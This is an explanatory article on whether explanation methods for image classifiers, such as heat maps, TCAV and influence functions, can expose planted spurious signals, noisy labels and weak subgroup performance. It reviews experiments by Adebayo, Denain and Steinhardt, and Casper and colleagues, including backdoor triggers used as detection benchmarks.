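# Spurious Signals, Noisy Labels and Worst-Subgroup Performance as Tests for Explanation Methods in Machine Learning

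## What are the three problems, and why were these three chosen?

An explanation method in machine learning produces information meant to show people why a trained model gives its outputs. Developers use these methods to check models before release, and regulators are interested in them because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contain language about explaining automated decisions. The methods themselves are hard to check. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a large model's outputs, so a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one.

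Researchers can get around this in one way by taking a model with a known fault and checking whether the explanation reveals it. Three faults recur in this work: the model relies on a signal unrelated to the task, some of its training labels are wrong, or it performs badly on one subgroup of cases. *Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves*, a slide deck from 2022 or later, groups the three as "canonical problems" and demands that researchers test every new explanation method against them.

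### Trained models and three ways to explain them

The models in question come from supervised learning. A developer collects $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ (a photograph, say) and a label $y_i$ ("husky"), and picks a family of functions $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, the parameters. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the output for one example lies from its label. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

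$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

All three faults can arise even when this search works as intended. The formula takes the labels as given, so a wrong label counts as much as a right one. The search can settle on a model that uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor or a zoologist would accept it as a reason. Because the quantity being minimized is an average, a small group of examples contributes little to it.

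Post hoc methods compute explanations from a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) cites a count of about 46 such methods for images alone. He tests methods from three families.

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The simplest version, the gradient map, computes how quickly the model's score for one class would change with a small change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a neutral "baseline" image to the real one. LIME alters the input many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple model that imitates the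 original near that input. In the best-known use of LIME, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a classifier was using snow in the picture to tell huskies from wolves.

A heat map shows where in a picture the model is sensitive, but not what it is sensitive to. Concept activation methods start from a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. In TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the user collects images that show the concept and other images that do not. Each image produces a list of numbers in some inner layer of the network, and the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The classifier's weights form a vector $v_C$ that points towards the concept within that layer. The method computes $\nabla_{h} f_k(x) \cdot v_C$, the rate at which the score for class $k$ rises as the layer's values $h$ move in that direction. If the score for "zebra"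 rises steeply in the direction of stripes, the output depends on stripes. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and found pictures for.

Training-point ranking turns from the input to the training data. It orders the training examples by their estimated effect on a prediction or on the loss for one test case. In principle one could measure the effect by deleting each example in turn and training again, but that means $n$ further trainings. Koh and Liang (2017) used an approximation from statistics, the influence function. Suppose that a training example $z_i$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average. The parameters then settle at a new minimum, where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero. Expanding that condition around the old minimum, and dropping small terms, gives a shift in the parameters of about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$, where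 $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule turns this into an effect on the loss for a test example $z_t$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

A positive value means that more weight on $z_i$ would make the model worse on $z_t$. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, but the loss of a deep network is not. With millions of parameters, $H$ may also be too large to write down, let alone invert. Programs therefore approximate the product or use alternatives such as TracIn that need no inverse.

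### Definitions and cases

A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task, so that the correlation changes elsewhere. Adebayo illustrates it with pneumonia on chest X-rays. At one hospital the correlation between a hospital tag in the image and the pneumonia label is 0.8. At a second hospital no image carries a tag, and he puts the correlation at 0.0. A model that learned to use the tag at the first hospital will fail at the second. His formal definition generalises from this: a concept $z_j$ is spurious if its correlation with the label differs between two domains by at least a tolerance $\tau$,

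$$\big|\,\mathrm{corr}(z_j^{1}, y^{1}) - \mathrm{corr}(z_j^{2}, y^{2})\,\big| \ge \tau .$$

Adebayo chose this definition over a causal one because one can compute it without knowing how the data arose, but he concedes that it doesn't solve every problem. If every hospital tagged its sickest patients, the tag would correlate with the label everywhere, and the definition would count it as sound. It would also count a genuine symptom as spurious if the symptom's link to the disease varied between populations. Applying the definition therefore still requires the judgement of someone who knows the task.

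The hospital tag in his experiments is a deliberately planted fault. He pasted the letters "MGH" onto hand radiographs of children in the "pre-puberty" class and trained a network to sort the images by bone age. The closest natural case he cites comes from Badgeley and colleagues (2019), who found that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner used.

A noisy label is a wrong label in the data, and public datasets contain many of them. According to Adebayo, a check of a thousand random samples from Google Emotions, a collection of short texts with emotion labels, found errors in about 30 percent, and an analysis of the image collection MS COCO found errors in up to 37 percent of annotations, some 273,834 in all. The Google Emotions figure is somewhat uncertain, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a remark is annoyed or disappointed. But even half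 that rate would leave many wrong labels in the average loss that training minimises.

Poor performance on a subgroup needs a measure of its own, because the usual one hides it. Adebayo cites work by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) for the tendency of models to do worse on groups that are small in the data; their case was commercial software that classified faces by gender and made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. He also cites models trained on clinical notes whose performance differed by patients' race even after researchers had stripped out the markers of race. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy. Divide the test cases into predefined groups $g$ in a set $\mathcal{G}$, compute the accuracy within each, and take the lowest:

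$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $|g|$ is the number of cases in the group, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. If the model gets 98 percent of the large group and 60 percent of the small group right, it gives 882 + 60 = 942 correct answers. Its average accuracy is 94.2 percent, and its worst-group accuracy is 60 percent.

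Training does little about the gap because correcting an error raises the average by the same amount in either group. In this example, correcting the last 18 errors in the large group would add 1.8 points, as much as raising the small group's accuracy from 60 to 78 percent. The minimum also has weaknesses. Somebody must define the groups beforehand, and accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 100 images, an accuracy of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. With many tiny groups, the lowest score may reflect chance as much as the model's performance.

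Poor performance on a subgroup also differs from the other two problems because it is a pattern in a model's errors rather than a cause of them. Spurious signals or wrong labels often produce it. If a network identifies pre-puberty radiographs by a tag, it will perform worst on pre-puberty patients whose images lack the tag. If annotators mislabel one group more often than the rest, the model will learn that group badly. An explanation can therefore identify the subgroup on which a model fails without showing why it fails there.

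### Explanation as debugging

The slides define canonical problems as those that a research community "considers as important and is seeking to fix/address with its methods", and they list three: "Spurious Training Signals", "Noisy Labels" and "Worst-Performing Subgroup", the last with the word "Fairness" in brackets. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models that are interpretable by design, and her co-authors use "canonical problems" for different things, such as building sparse models (ones that use only a few features) for tabular data. The slides don't name their author, but it is probably Adebayo. The reasoning and the three families of methods match those in his thesis, and one slide on an attribution method called Guided BackProp mentions "a previous paper of mine". He has published on that method, though so have others.

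The author argues on the slides that whoever can fix a broken system understands it. Debugging means detecting and fixing a system's mistakes, and explainable machine learning is supposed to help people understand a model. The author therefore concludes that explainable machine learning is model debugging, and that it should be judged by whether it helps people find and fix faults.

Adebayo makes the case at greater length in his thesis. He takes the test of repair from Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the standard analysis techniques of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Scientists know how a microprocessor works, so they can check whether a technique gives the right account of it, which they cannot do for a brain. If a technique fails on the chip, there is little reason to trust it on the brain. The use of planted faults in machine learning rests on the same idea. Adebayo argues that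 a complex system fails because either a part or a connection between parts has failed, so repairing it requires knowing what each part does when it works and how the parts fit together. He holds that to know this is to understand the system.

He himself raises the objection that people fix devices by switching them off and on again, and gain no understanding from it. He replies that the trick is unreliable and will not prevent later breakdowns, and that understanding comes in levels anyway. This reply seems only partly successful. A developer could make a lasting improvement to a model by finding suspicious training labels, correcting them and retraining, all without learning anything about how the model uses its inputs. It is hard to see which level of understanding that repair reaches. The conclusion on the slides also does not follow as it stands. If the ability to fix a system implies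 understanding it, then debugging is one sufficient sign of understanding, but some people might still understand a model they cannot fix, or an explanation might have other uses. For example, a person refused a loan may want the reason even when the refusal was correct and there is no fault to find.

A further difficulty is that the argument from repair suits machines whose parts have known functions, such as the watches and nuclear power plants in the slides on complex systems. Engineers did not assign functions to the parts of a trained network, and the deck's author asks how anyone could debug a system whose concepts they do not understand. The author treats this as a reason to favour models that are interpretable by design. It also makes the task of post hoc methods harder than the comparison with ordinary debugging suggests.

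A more modest version of the argument avoids most of this. An earlier tutorial, *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions* (Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh, 2020), presented understanding as an aid to debugging. In its example, a person sees that a husky classifier relies on the wrong features and starts to fix it. This does not make understanding and debugging the same thing. But Adebayo reports that inspecting feature attributions has become a standard way to look for faults. If developers do use explanations for this purpose, it is fair to test whether the explanations help them find faults, whatever understanding turns out to be.

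The deck contains another reason for wanting fixed problems, under the heading "The Moving Substrate Problem". Every few years researchers change their models' architecture, loss or training procedure, and findings about explanations often fail to carry over. The slides give the example of adversarial training, in which the developer trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. What researchers had learned from ordinary training did not transfer to these networks. A stable list of problems would at least let researchers ask the same question about each new kind of model, though the author does not draw this connection. The slides also call for researchers to describe the full setting of any test, from the type of data and the architecture to the intended user, so that the answers can be compared.

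### What counts as a bug

Using explanations for debugging requires a definition of "bug", a word that has had several meanings in the field. Lertvittayakumjorn (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging (EBHD) of NLP Models*, lists three: an error in the code, as in ordinary software; a test error that is especially damaging or hard to explain; and contamination in the training or prediction process. He adopts the third, which comes from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020). They define it as contamination that causes the model either to make incorrect predictions or to learn "error-causing associations".

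In the thesis Adebayo keeps the idea of contamination and adds a formal condition. A model bug occurs on an example $x_k$ with true label $y_k$ when

$$\lVert f_\theta(x_k) - y_k \rVert_p \ge \tau,$$

where the user chooses the tolerance $\tau$ and the way of measuring distance. His illustration is a house worth $100,000. A user who can live with an error of up to $10,000 would not count a slightly low estimate as a bug, but would count an estimate of $50,000.

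The formal condition identifies a bug by its symptom rather than by the contamination that causes it. If a network classifies a radiograph correctly because of the tag, then under the formal condition it has no bug until the tag misleads it on another image. Under the 2020 wording, the association it learned is already a fault. The older wording is therefore more useful for catching the fault before the model is used on patients.

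Adebayo also extends the condition from one example to a set of examples, which allows it to cover group disparity. If the set contains the houses in a postal district where many members of one ethnic group live, a large error over the set violates fairness.

In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues sorted bugs by source. Data contamination covers defects in the training inputs or labels, including spurious correlations and labelling errors. Model contamination covers defects in the parameters, for instance when faulty code resets trained weights to their starting values. Test-time contamination covers defects in the input when the model is used, such as an image of a kind absent from the training data. The thesis instead divides bugs mainly by phase. Learning-phase bugs prevent training from succeeding at all, while prediction-phase bugs show up only once the model is in use. All the faults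 named above belong to the prediction phase, to which Adebayo adds frozen layers, mismatched pre-processing and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause wrong predictions).

From this longer list he concentrates on spurious correlations and noisy labels. The thesis abstract mentions poor performance on small subgroups in the same sentence as those two, but he covers it in a separate chapter and approaches it through labels. There he asks which training examples an engineer should relabel to reduce a disparity between groups, for example when a model's predicted probabilities are less reliable for group A than for group B. The deck, by contrast, lists all three problems as equals.

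### The case for these three

The slides give examples of the faults but no reason for choosing them over others, so one has to infer the reason from the thesis and the faults themselves.

The three problems are common. Adebayo writes that label errors are the norm in datasets labelled by crowds of paid annotators, and he cites evidence that a network can pick up a spurious association from as few as three training examples. The problems can also hurt people, since developers build models for bail decisions, credit and medical diagnosis. The harm can be uneven. In all six datasets where Adebayo flipped labels, the models' stated probabilities lost more reliability for the smallest group than for the largest.

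An experimenter can also create all three problems deliberately. It takes little effort to paste a tag onto one class of radiographs, flip a tenth of the labels, or remove most of one group from the training data. The experimenter then knows what a good explanation should reveal, which is usually unknown when faults occur naturally.

Other faults also meet these criteria. Resetting a network's weights is just as easy, and Adebayo and colleagues included it in their tests. But a network with random weights mostly guesses, so an ordinary accuracy check exposes the fault and nobody needs an explanation to find it. Such a check can miss the three canonical faults. A test set from the same hospital contains the same tags, and average accuracy hides poor performance on a small group. Wrong labels do lower accuracy. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels in a task of telling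 birds from dogs, the network reached 88 percent accuracy on the test set, against 94 percent for a network trained without the flips. But a developer who saw only the 88 percent would have no particular reason to suspect the labels.

Unfamiliar inputs at test time are harder to leave off the list. They are common and can do harm, and a tester can plant them, for example by giving a picture of a shirt to a network trained to read digits. They belong on the list about as much as the three problems already there, which suggests that the number three is partly a convention. The case for testing more than one fault is stronger. In Adebayo's tests, training-point ranking ranked mislabelled examples highly, while feature attribution did not help to find them, so a test on a single fault could have made either kind of method look better or worse than it is.

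A spurious signal is easy to plant, for example by pasting a tag into the corner of an image. The drawback is that the person who planted it knows where to look, unlike a developer with an untested model. Adebayo cites networks that predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although nobody has established which image features they use.

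## Can an explanation reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal?

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on spurious signals both known and unknown to the tester. They trained image classifiers on data containing a spurious signal, confirmed that the classifiers relied on it, and compared the explanations for these classifiers with those for classifiers that did not rely on it.

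### Planting the signal and confirming that the model uses it

Each classifier sorted hand radiographs into five age categories, graded arthritis on knee radiographs from 0 to 4, or told ten breeds of dog apart. For each task, the researchers altered the training images of only one class. The signals were the hospital tag already described, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. The researchers count the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. They knew which part of the image each signal occupied, so they knew which pixels a correct heat map should highlight.

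Training on contaminated images does not guarantee that a network will use the signal. Adebayo and colleagues therefore computed a "spurious score" for each network. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not already assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to that class. If $x^{+c}$ is the image $x$ with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the marked class, the score is

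$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\big[\arg\max f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x) \neq j\big].$$

Suppose a network places 200 untagged radiographs in classes other than pre-puberty. If 180 of them move to pre-puberty once the tester adds the tag, the score is 180/200 = 0.90. A network that scores above 0.85 for any of the signals counts as a "spurious model". A "normal model" must score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class, so no signal could move more than 19 of these 200 radiographs to pre-puberty.

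The score measures how a network's output changes when the image is changed, so it gives direct evidence of reliance without depending on any explanation being right. But a network whose output the tag changes half of the time falls between the two thresholds. It counts as neither spurious nor normal, and the experiments do not cover it, although such partial reliance may well be more common outside the laboratory.

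### How the methods compute their scores

Write $f_k(x)$ for the network's score for class $k$ on image $x$. The gradient map is $|\nabla_x f_k(x)|$. SmoothGrad, with $N$ noisy copies of the image and random noise $n_i$, is

$$M_{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x f_k(x + n_i).$$

Adebayo and colleagues used 50 copies, and noise with a standard deviation of 15 percent of the range of input values. For Integrated Gradients they used an all-black baseline image $\bar{x}$:

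$$M_{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_x f_k\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because of the first factor, a pixel as black as the baseline always scores zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. This is a drawback for radiographs, where much of the background is dark.

Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient itself. Many image networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive values on and replace negative values with zero. When a program works backwards from the class score to the pixels, the ordinary gradient $g$ gets through a ReLU only if the unit's input $b$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires $g$ to be positive:

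$$g' = \mathbf{1}[b>0]\;\mathbf{1}[g>0]\; g .$$

It therefore discards negative influences at every such unit, and the map it produces is no longer the true gradient of the class score.

TCAV starts from the sensitivity $\nabla_h f_k(x)\cdot v_C$ of the class score to a concept direction $v_C$ inside the network. The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which this sensitivity is positive:

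$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : \nabla_h f_k(x)\cdot v_C > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

For the hand radiographs, the concepts were the parts that a radiologist inspects to judge age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. The researchers also used the spurious signals as concepts. They trained the linear classifier behind each concept 100 times and applied significance tests to guard against directions that arose by chance.

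They used influence functions to rank training points. The loss of a deep network violates the assumptions behind the formula, so they trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences on that model. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's, so the rankings describe a close approximation of each network.

### Three measures

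Two kinds of model and two kinds of image give several pairs of explanations to compare. Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures, and a variant of the third that uses the ideal explanation, which highlights only the signal.

| Measure | First explanation | Second explanation | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, image with the signal | The ideal explanation | The method points to the signal |
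| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the signal | Normal model, image without the signal | A developer who sees only such images gets no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the signal | Spurious model, image with the signal | A sound model's explanation resembles a faulty model's |
| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model, image with the signal | The ideal explanation | The method points to a signal that the model does not use |

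For heat maps, they measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual structure of two images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. For the other two families, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution.

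### What the heat maps revealed

These are the average scores for the hand radiographs:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
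| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

If the tester knows about the tag and explains a tagged image, the heat map highlights the tag. Scores were somewhat lower on the knee radiographs (0.47 to 0.76) than on the dogs (0.71 to 0.88). The stripes gave similar results.

False alarms weaken this success. On tagged hand radiographs, gradient maps matched the ideal explanation at 0.65 for spurious models and 0.56 for normal models, which ignore the tag. On the dog photographs, the match was 0.71 for models that used the tag and higher, at 0.76, for those that did not. A developer could hardly tell from one such map which kind of model had produced it. These methods may highlight the tag simply because it stands out in the picture.

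A tester who already suspects the tag can also do better by pasting it onto other images and counting how many change class. The researchers computed the spurious score this way, so the test separates the two kinds of model by construction. A heat map therefore contributes little when the signal is known and easy to add to an image.

The blur scores were low even though the tester knew about the blur, and they stayed low on the knee radiographs (0.13 to 0.31) and the dogs (0.29 to 0.35). Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness for non-visible signals in 2021. However, another table in the appendix of the 2022 paper, which has an undefined row label, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand radiographs. The size of the failure is therefore less certain than the main results suggest.

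The cause-for-concern measure represents a developer who does not know about the signal. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75 on it across the three tasks with the tag, so its maps for faulty and sound models did look alike. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps for faulty and sound models differed quite a lot. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag, but the scores cannot show whether this is right without a comparison between two sound models. If the maps of two sound models with different random starting weights also score only 0.37, the difference between faulty and sound models is no sign of a fault. If they score 0.8, the difference could warn a developer who has a sound model for comparison. A stronger reason for the conclusion is that a heat map of an untagged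 image has no tag to highlight.

### Concepts and training examples

TCAV also detected the visible signals, the tag and the stripes, when the tester included them among the concepts. The statistical test then found a significant difference between the concept rankings of faulty and sound models, but it found none for the blur. When the tester used only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, the test found no significant difference for any signal. Adebayo and colleagues interpret this as high similarity, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than measuring similarity directly. TCAV did better than the heat maps on false alarms, since it did not indicate that normal models relied on the signals.

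When a test image contained the signal, training-point ranking put more training images with the signal at the top of the list if the model relied on it. This held for all three signals, including the blur. But the developer still had to choose a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A popular summary of such rankings, the fraction of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, could also mislead. High values are supposed to be good, but every tagged training image belonged to the pre-puberty class, so reliance on the tag raised the value and would have led a developer who trusted it to prefer the faulty model.

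### Two kinds of ignorance

Adebayo and colleagues explain that the unknown case is hard for all three families because success depends on a choice the developer makes before running the method. A heat map can reveal the tag only if the developer picks an image that carries it and asks for an explanation of the class that the tag stands for. For TCAV, the developer must think of the tag as a concept and collect examples of it. For training-point ranking, the developer must pick a tagged test image.

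This argument is sound, but a developer who doesn't know that the tag matters may still have thousands of tagged images. In the experiment, every pre-puberty training radiograph carries the tag, so anyone who made heat maps for that class's training images would see the tag immediately. The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the developer sees only untagged images. That seems realistic for an auditor who receives a finished model without its data, but much less so for the team that trained it.

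Whether an explanation reveals the signal therefore depends heavily on how often the signal appears in the available images. If a fifth of the images in a class carry it, a random sample of ten will include at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent. If one image in 3,000 carries it, a random sample of a hundred has about a 3 percent chance of including one.

A method called ACE is meant to find concepts without anyone having to think of them in advance. It cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their contaminated images, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

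Diffuse signals such as blur are also hard to identify from a heat map. Even a perfect heat map of a model that relies on blur would only highlight the background, and the developer would still have to work out whether the model was responding to the background's colour, content or sharpness.

### Cases in which explanations found the signal

The best evidence on the other side comes from a signal that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks. The heat maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's output among the pixels so that their scores add up to the output. On certain horse pictures,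 the map concentrated on the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and according to the researchers nobody had noticed.

They then checked the finding by changing the images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a deep network that they trained for the same task. The heat maps had suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, and changing the images confirmed it. This check avoids the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues later measured.

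Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a way to search through many heat maps at once. It computes a heat map for every image of a class and sorts the maps into clusters, which a person then inspects. For the horses it produced four clusters: horse and rider, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For the deep network's aeroplane class, it revealed that the network had learned to use the padding at the borders of pictures, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the heat maps by hand. The network needed square inputs, so a program had added padding to non-square pictures, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's outputs.

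So an explanation can reveal that a deep network relies on a previously unknown signal. But both signals suited the method well, because they were present in the available data and always appeared in similar places, which makes heat maps form clusters.

The husky classifier is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) intentionally built a bad classifier to see whether people would spot the problem with LIME's help. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of a network called Inception. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom. LIME thus displayed a signal that its inventors had put there, in a model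 that had little chance to learn anything better.

Another experiment in the same paper was more like the later tests. The researchers added ten artificial features to their data. In the training and validation sets, each feature appeared in 10 percent of the examples of one class and 20 percent of the other, while in the test set it appeared equally often in both. They trained pairs of models whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percent of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 percent, so validation accuracy could not identify the better model. A simulated user who distrusted any artificial feature in an explanation chose the better model more reliably with LIME than with a simple greedy method. But the simulated user already knew which features were artificial, so this experiment also tested known signals.

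Adebayo and colleagues had reported a favourable result for attribution in a 2020 paper. They trained a network on images in which they had pasted all the birds onto sky and all the dogs onto bamboo forest. The network sorted empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97 percent accuracy, confirming that it had learned the association. They then compared the heat maps of 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct heat map. The strict version gave all the weight to the background. The relaxed version weighted the background by the method's attribution for the background alone.

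All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed version. On the strict version, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. One of those variants, VarGrad, had the highest relaxed score, 0.98, but a strict score of 0.075. The strict scores are probably the better guide, because the relaxed version partly compares a method with its own output. The researchers calibrated their scores against random noise. A normal model would have been a more demanding comparison, given how much its maps resembled the right answer in the 2022 experiments.

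### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the comparison between normal models that the cause-for-concern measure lacked. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with identical settings apart from the random seed. They then assembled 24 anomalous networks of the same design. For an image $x$, let $z$ be the explanation from the suspect network and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the explanations from the $n$ normal ones. The anomaly score is

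$$A = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\tfrac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $d$ is a measure of visual distance. The denominator is the typical distance between two normal networks, so a score well above 1 indicates an explanation that differs more than chance would produce. A method "detects" a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary test images is higher than that of every normal network.

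One study tested five explanation methods. Four were attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, which highlights large regions of an image, and the fifth draws a "caricature" of what a layer responds to. All five did well on stark anomalies, but most of these also lowered ordinary accuracy and would have been noticed without an explanation method. Results on subtle anomalies were poor or mixed. No method detected a network trained without one of the classes, or one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

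Four of the subtle cases involved a spurious signal, the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 percent of the training images. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks, and still did when Denain and Steinhardt changed the distance measure. Guided Backpropagation detected two, and the other methods detected one each. The 50 test images did not carry the printed number, so Integrated Gradients passed a test close to the situation that the cause-for-concern measure describes. However, it detected only one of six networks with backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data.

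A second test measured how well a method could pick out the images on which a network behaved oddly. Results were given as the probability that a random abnormal image had a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the printed numbers, Integrated Gradients reached 0.77 to 0.85 in the three partially contaminated networks but only 0.42 in the fully contaminated one. Denain and Steinhardt call this surprising. A possible reason is that a network trained only on numbered images also behaves oddly on images without numbers, so neither set is really normal for it. Grad-CAM stayed close to guessing in all four networks (0.53 to 0.55). Across all methods and anomalies, 54 percent of the results in this test fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

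Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, and they regard failures as stronger evidence than passes. Their normal networks were unusually similar to one another, which made anomalies easier to spot. Few developers could train a dozen sound copies of a model for comparison, and those who could would presumably use one of them instead of the flawed model. A developer who detects an anomaly this way also learns only that something is unusual, not what it is.

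### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used backdoors as a benchmark for explanation methods. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier by contaminating about one training image in 3,000, or one in 1,500 for some triggers. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face meant to make the model predict "bullfrog"; four were styles, such as a jellybean texture over the whole picture; and four were everyday objects, such as a fork, meant to produce the label "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of images, but the objects worked on only 31 to 43 percent. Five of the twelve triggers would have missed the 0.85 that Adebayo and colleagues required of a spurious model, so the benchmark includes some of the partial reliance that their experiments left out.

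Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patch, an advantage that a developer would not have. They measured how well each heat map correlated with the patch's true position, and did the same for an edge detector, which marks sharp outlines in an image without using the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and most of the rest struggled to match it.

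This seems to conflict with the results of Denain and Steinhardt, whose four attribution methods all picked out images with backdoor triggers almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 or more. The triggers and measures differed, but Denain and Steinhardt's use of reference models may also explain part of the difference. Any heat map partly reflects the picture itself, such as its edges and bright objects. Subtracting what normal networks produce for the same picture removes that part and leaves the effect of the fault. Casper and colleagues, like Adebayo and colleagues, scored the raw heat map, which is what a developer normally sees.

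The main part of the benchmark covers the case where developers have no images of the trigger. Feature synthesis methods construct new images that push the network towards a chosen class, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own by showing the results to people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The best methods did clearly better, but none reached 50 percent, and none worked for the style triggers. Like the blur, these triggers affect large areas of the picture without adding an object.

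One of the new methods, SNAFUE, also found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large set of natural image patches for those that fool the network when pasted into another picture. For example, adding young children to a picture of a tandem bicycle led the network to call it a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute this error to bias in the dataset, and it is much like relying on a spurious signal. Because the search pastes in the patches and checks the output, it has already tested that a successful patch fools the network.

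Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also doubt that failure on 12 triggers and a multiple-choice survey should count heavily against a method.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The experiments up to 2023 used image classifiers that are now old. Several recent papers focus on finding the spurious signal, a step those experiments left to the developer. SpRAy is still one of the tools for this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on image tasks with little training data and very strong spurious correlations. They used it to label images by whether they carried the signal, because many methods for correcting a model need such labels. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images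 broke the correlation, but Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

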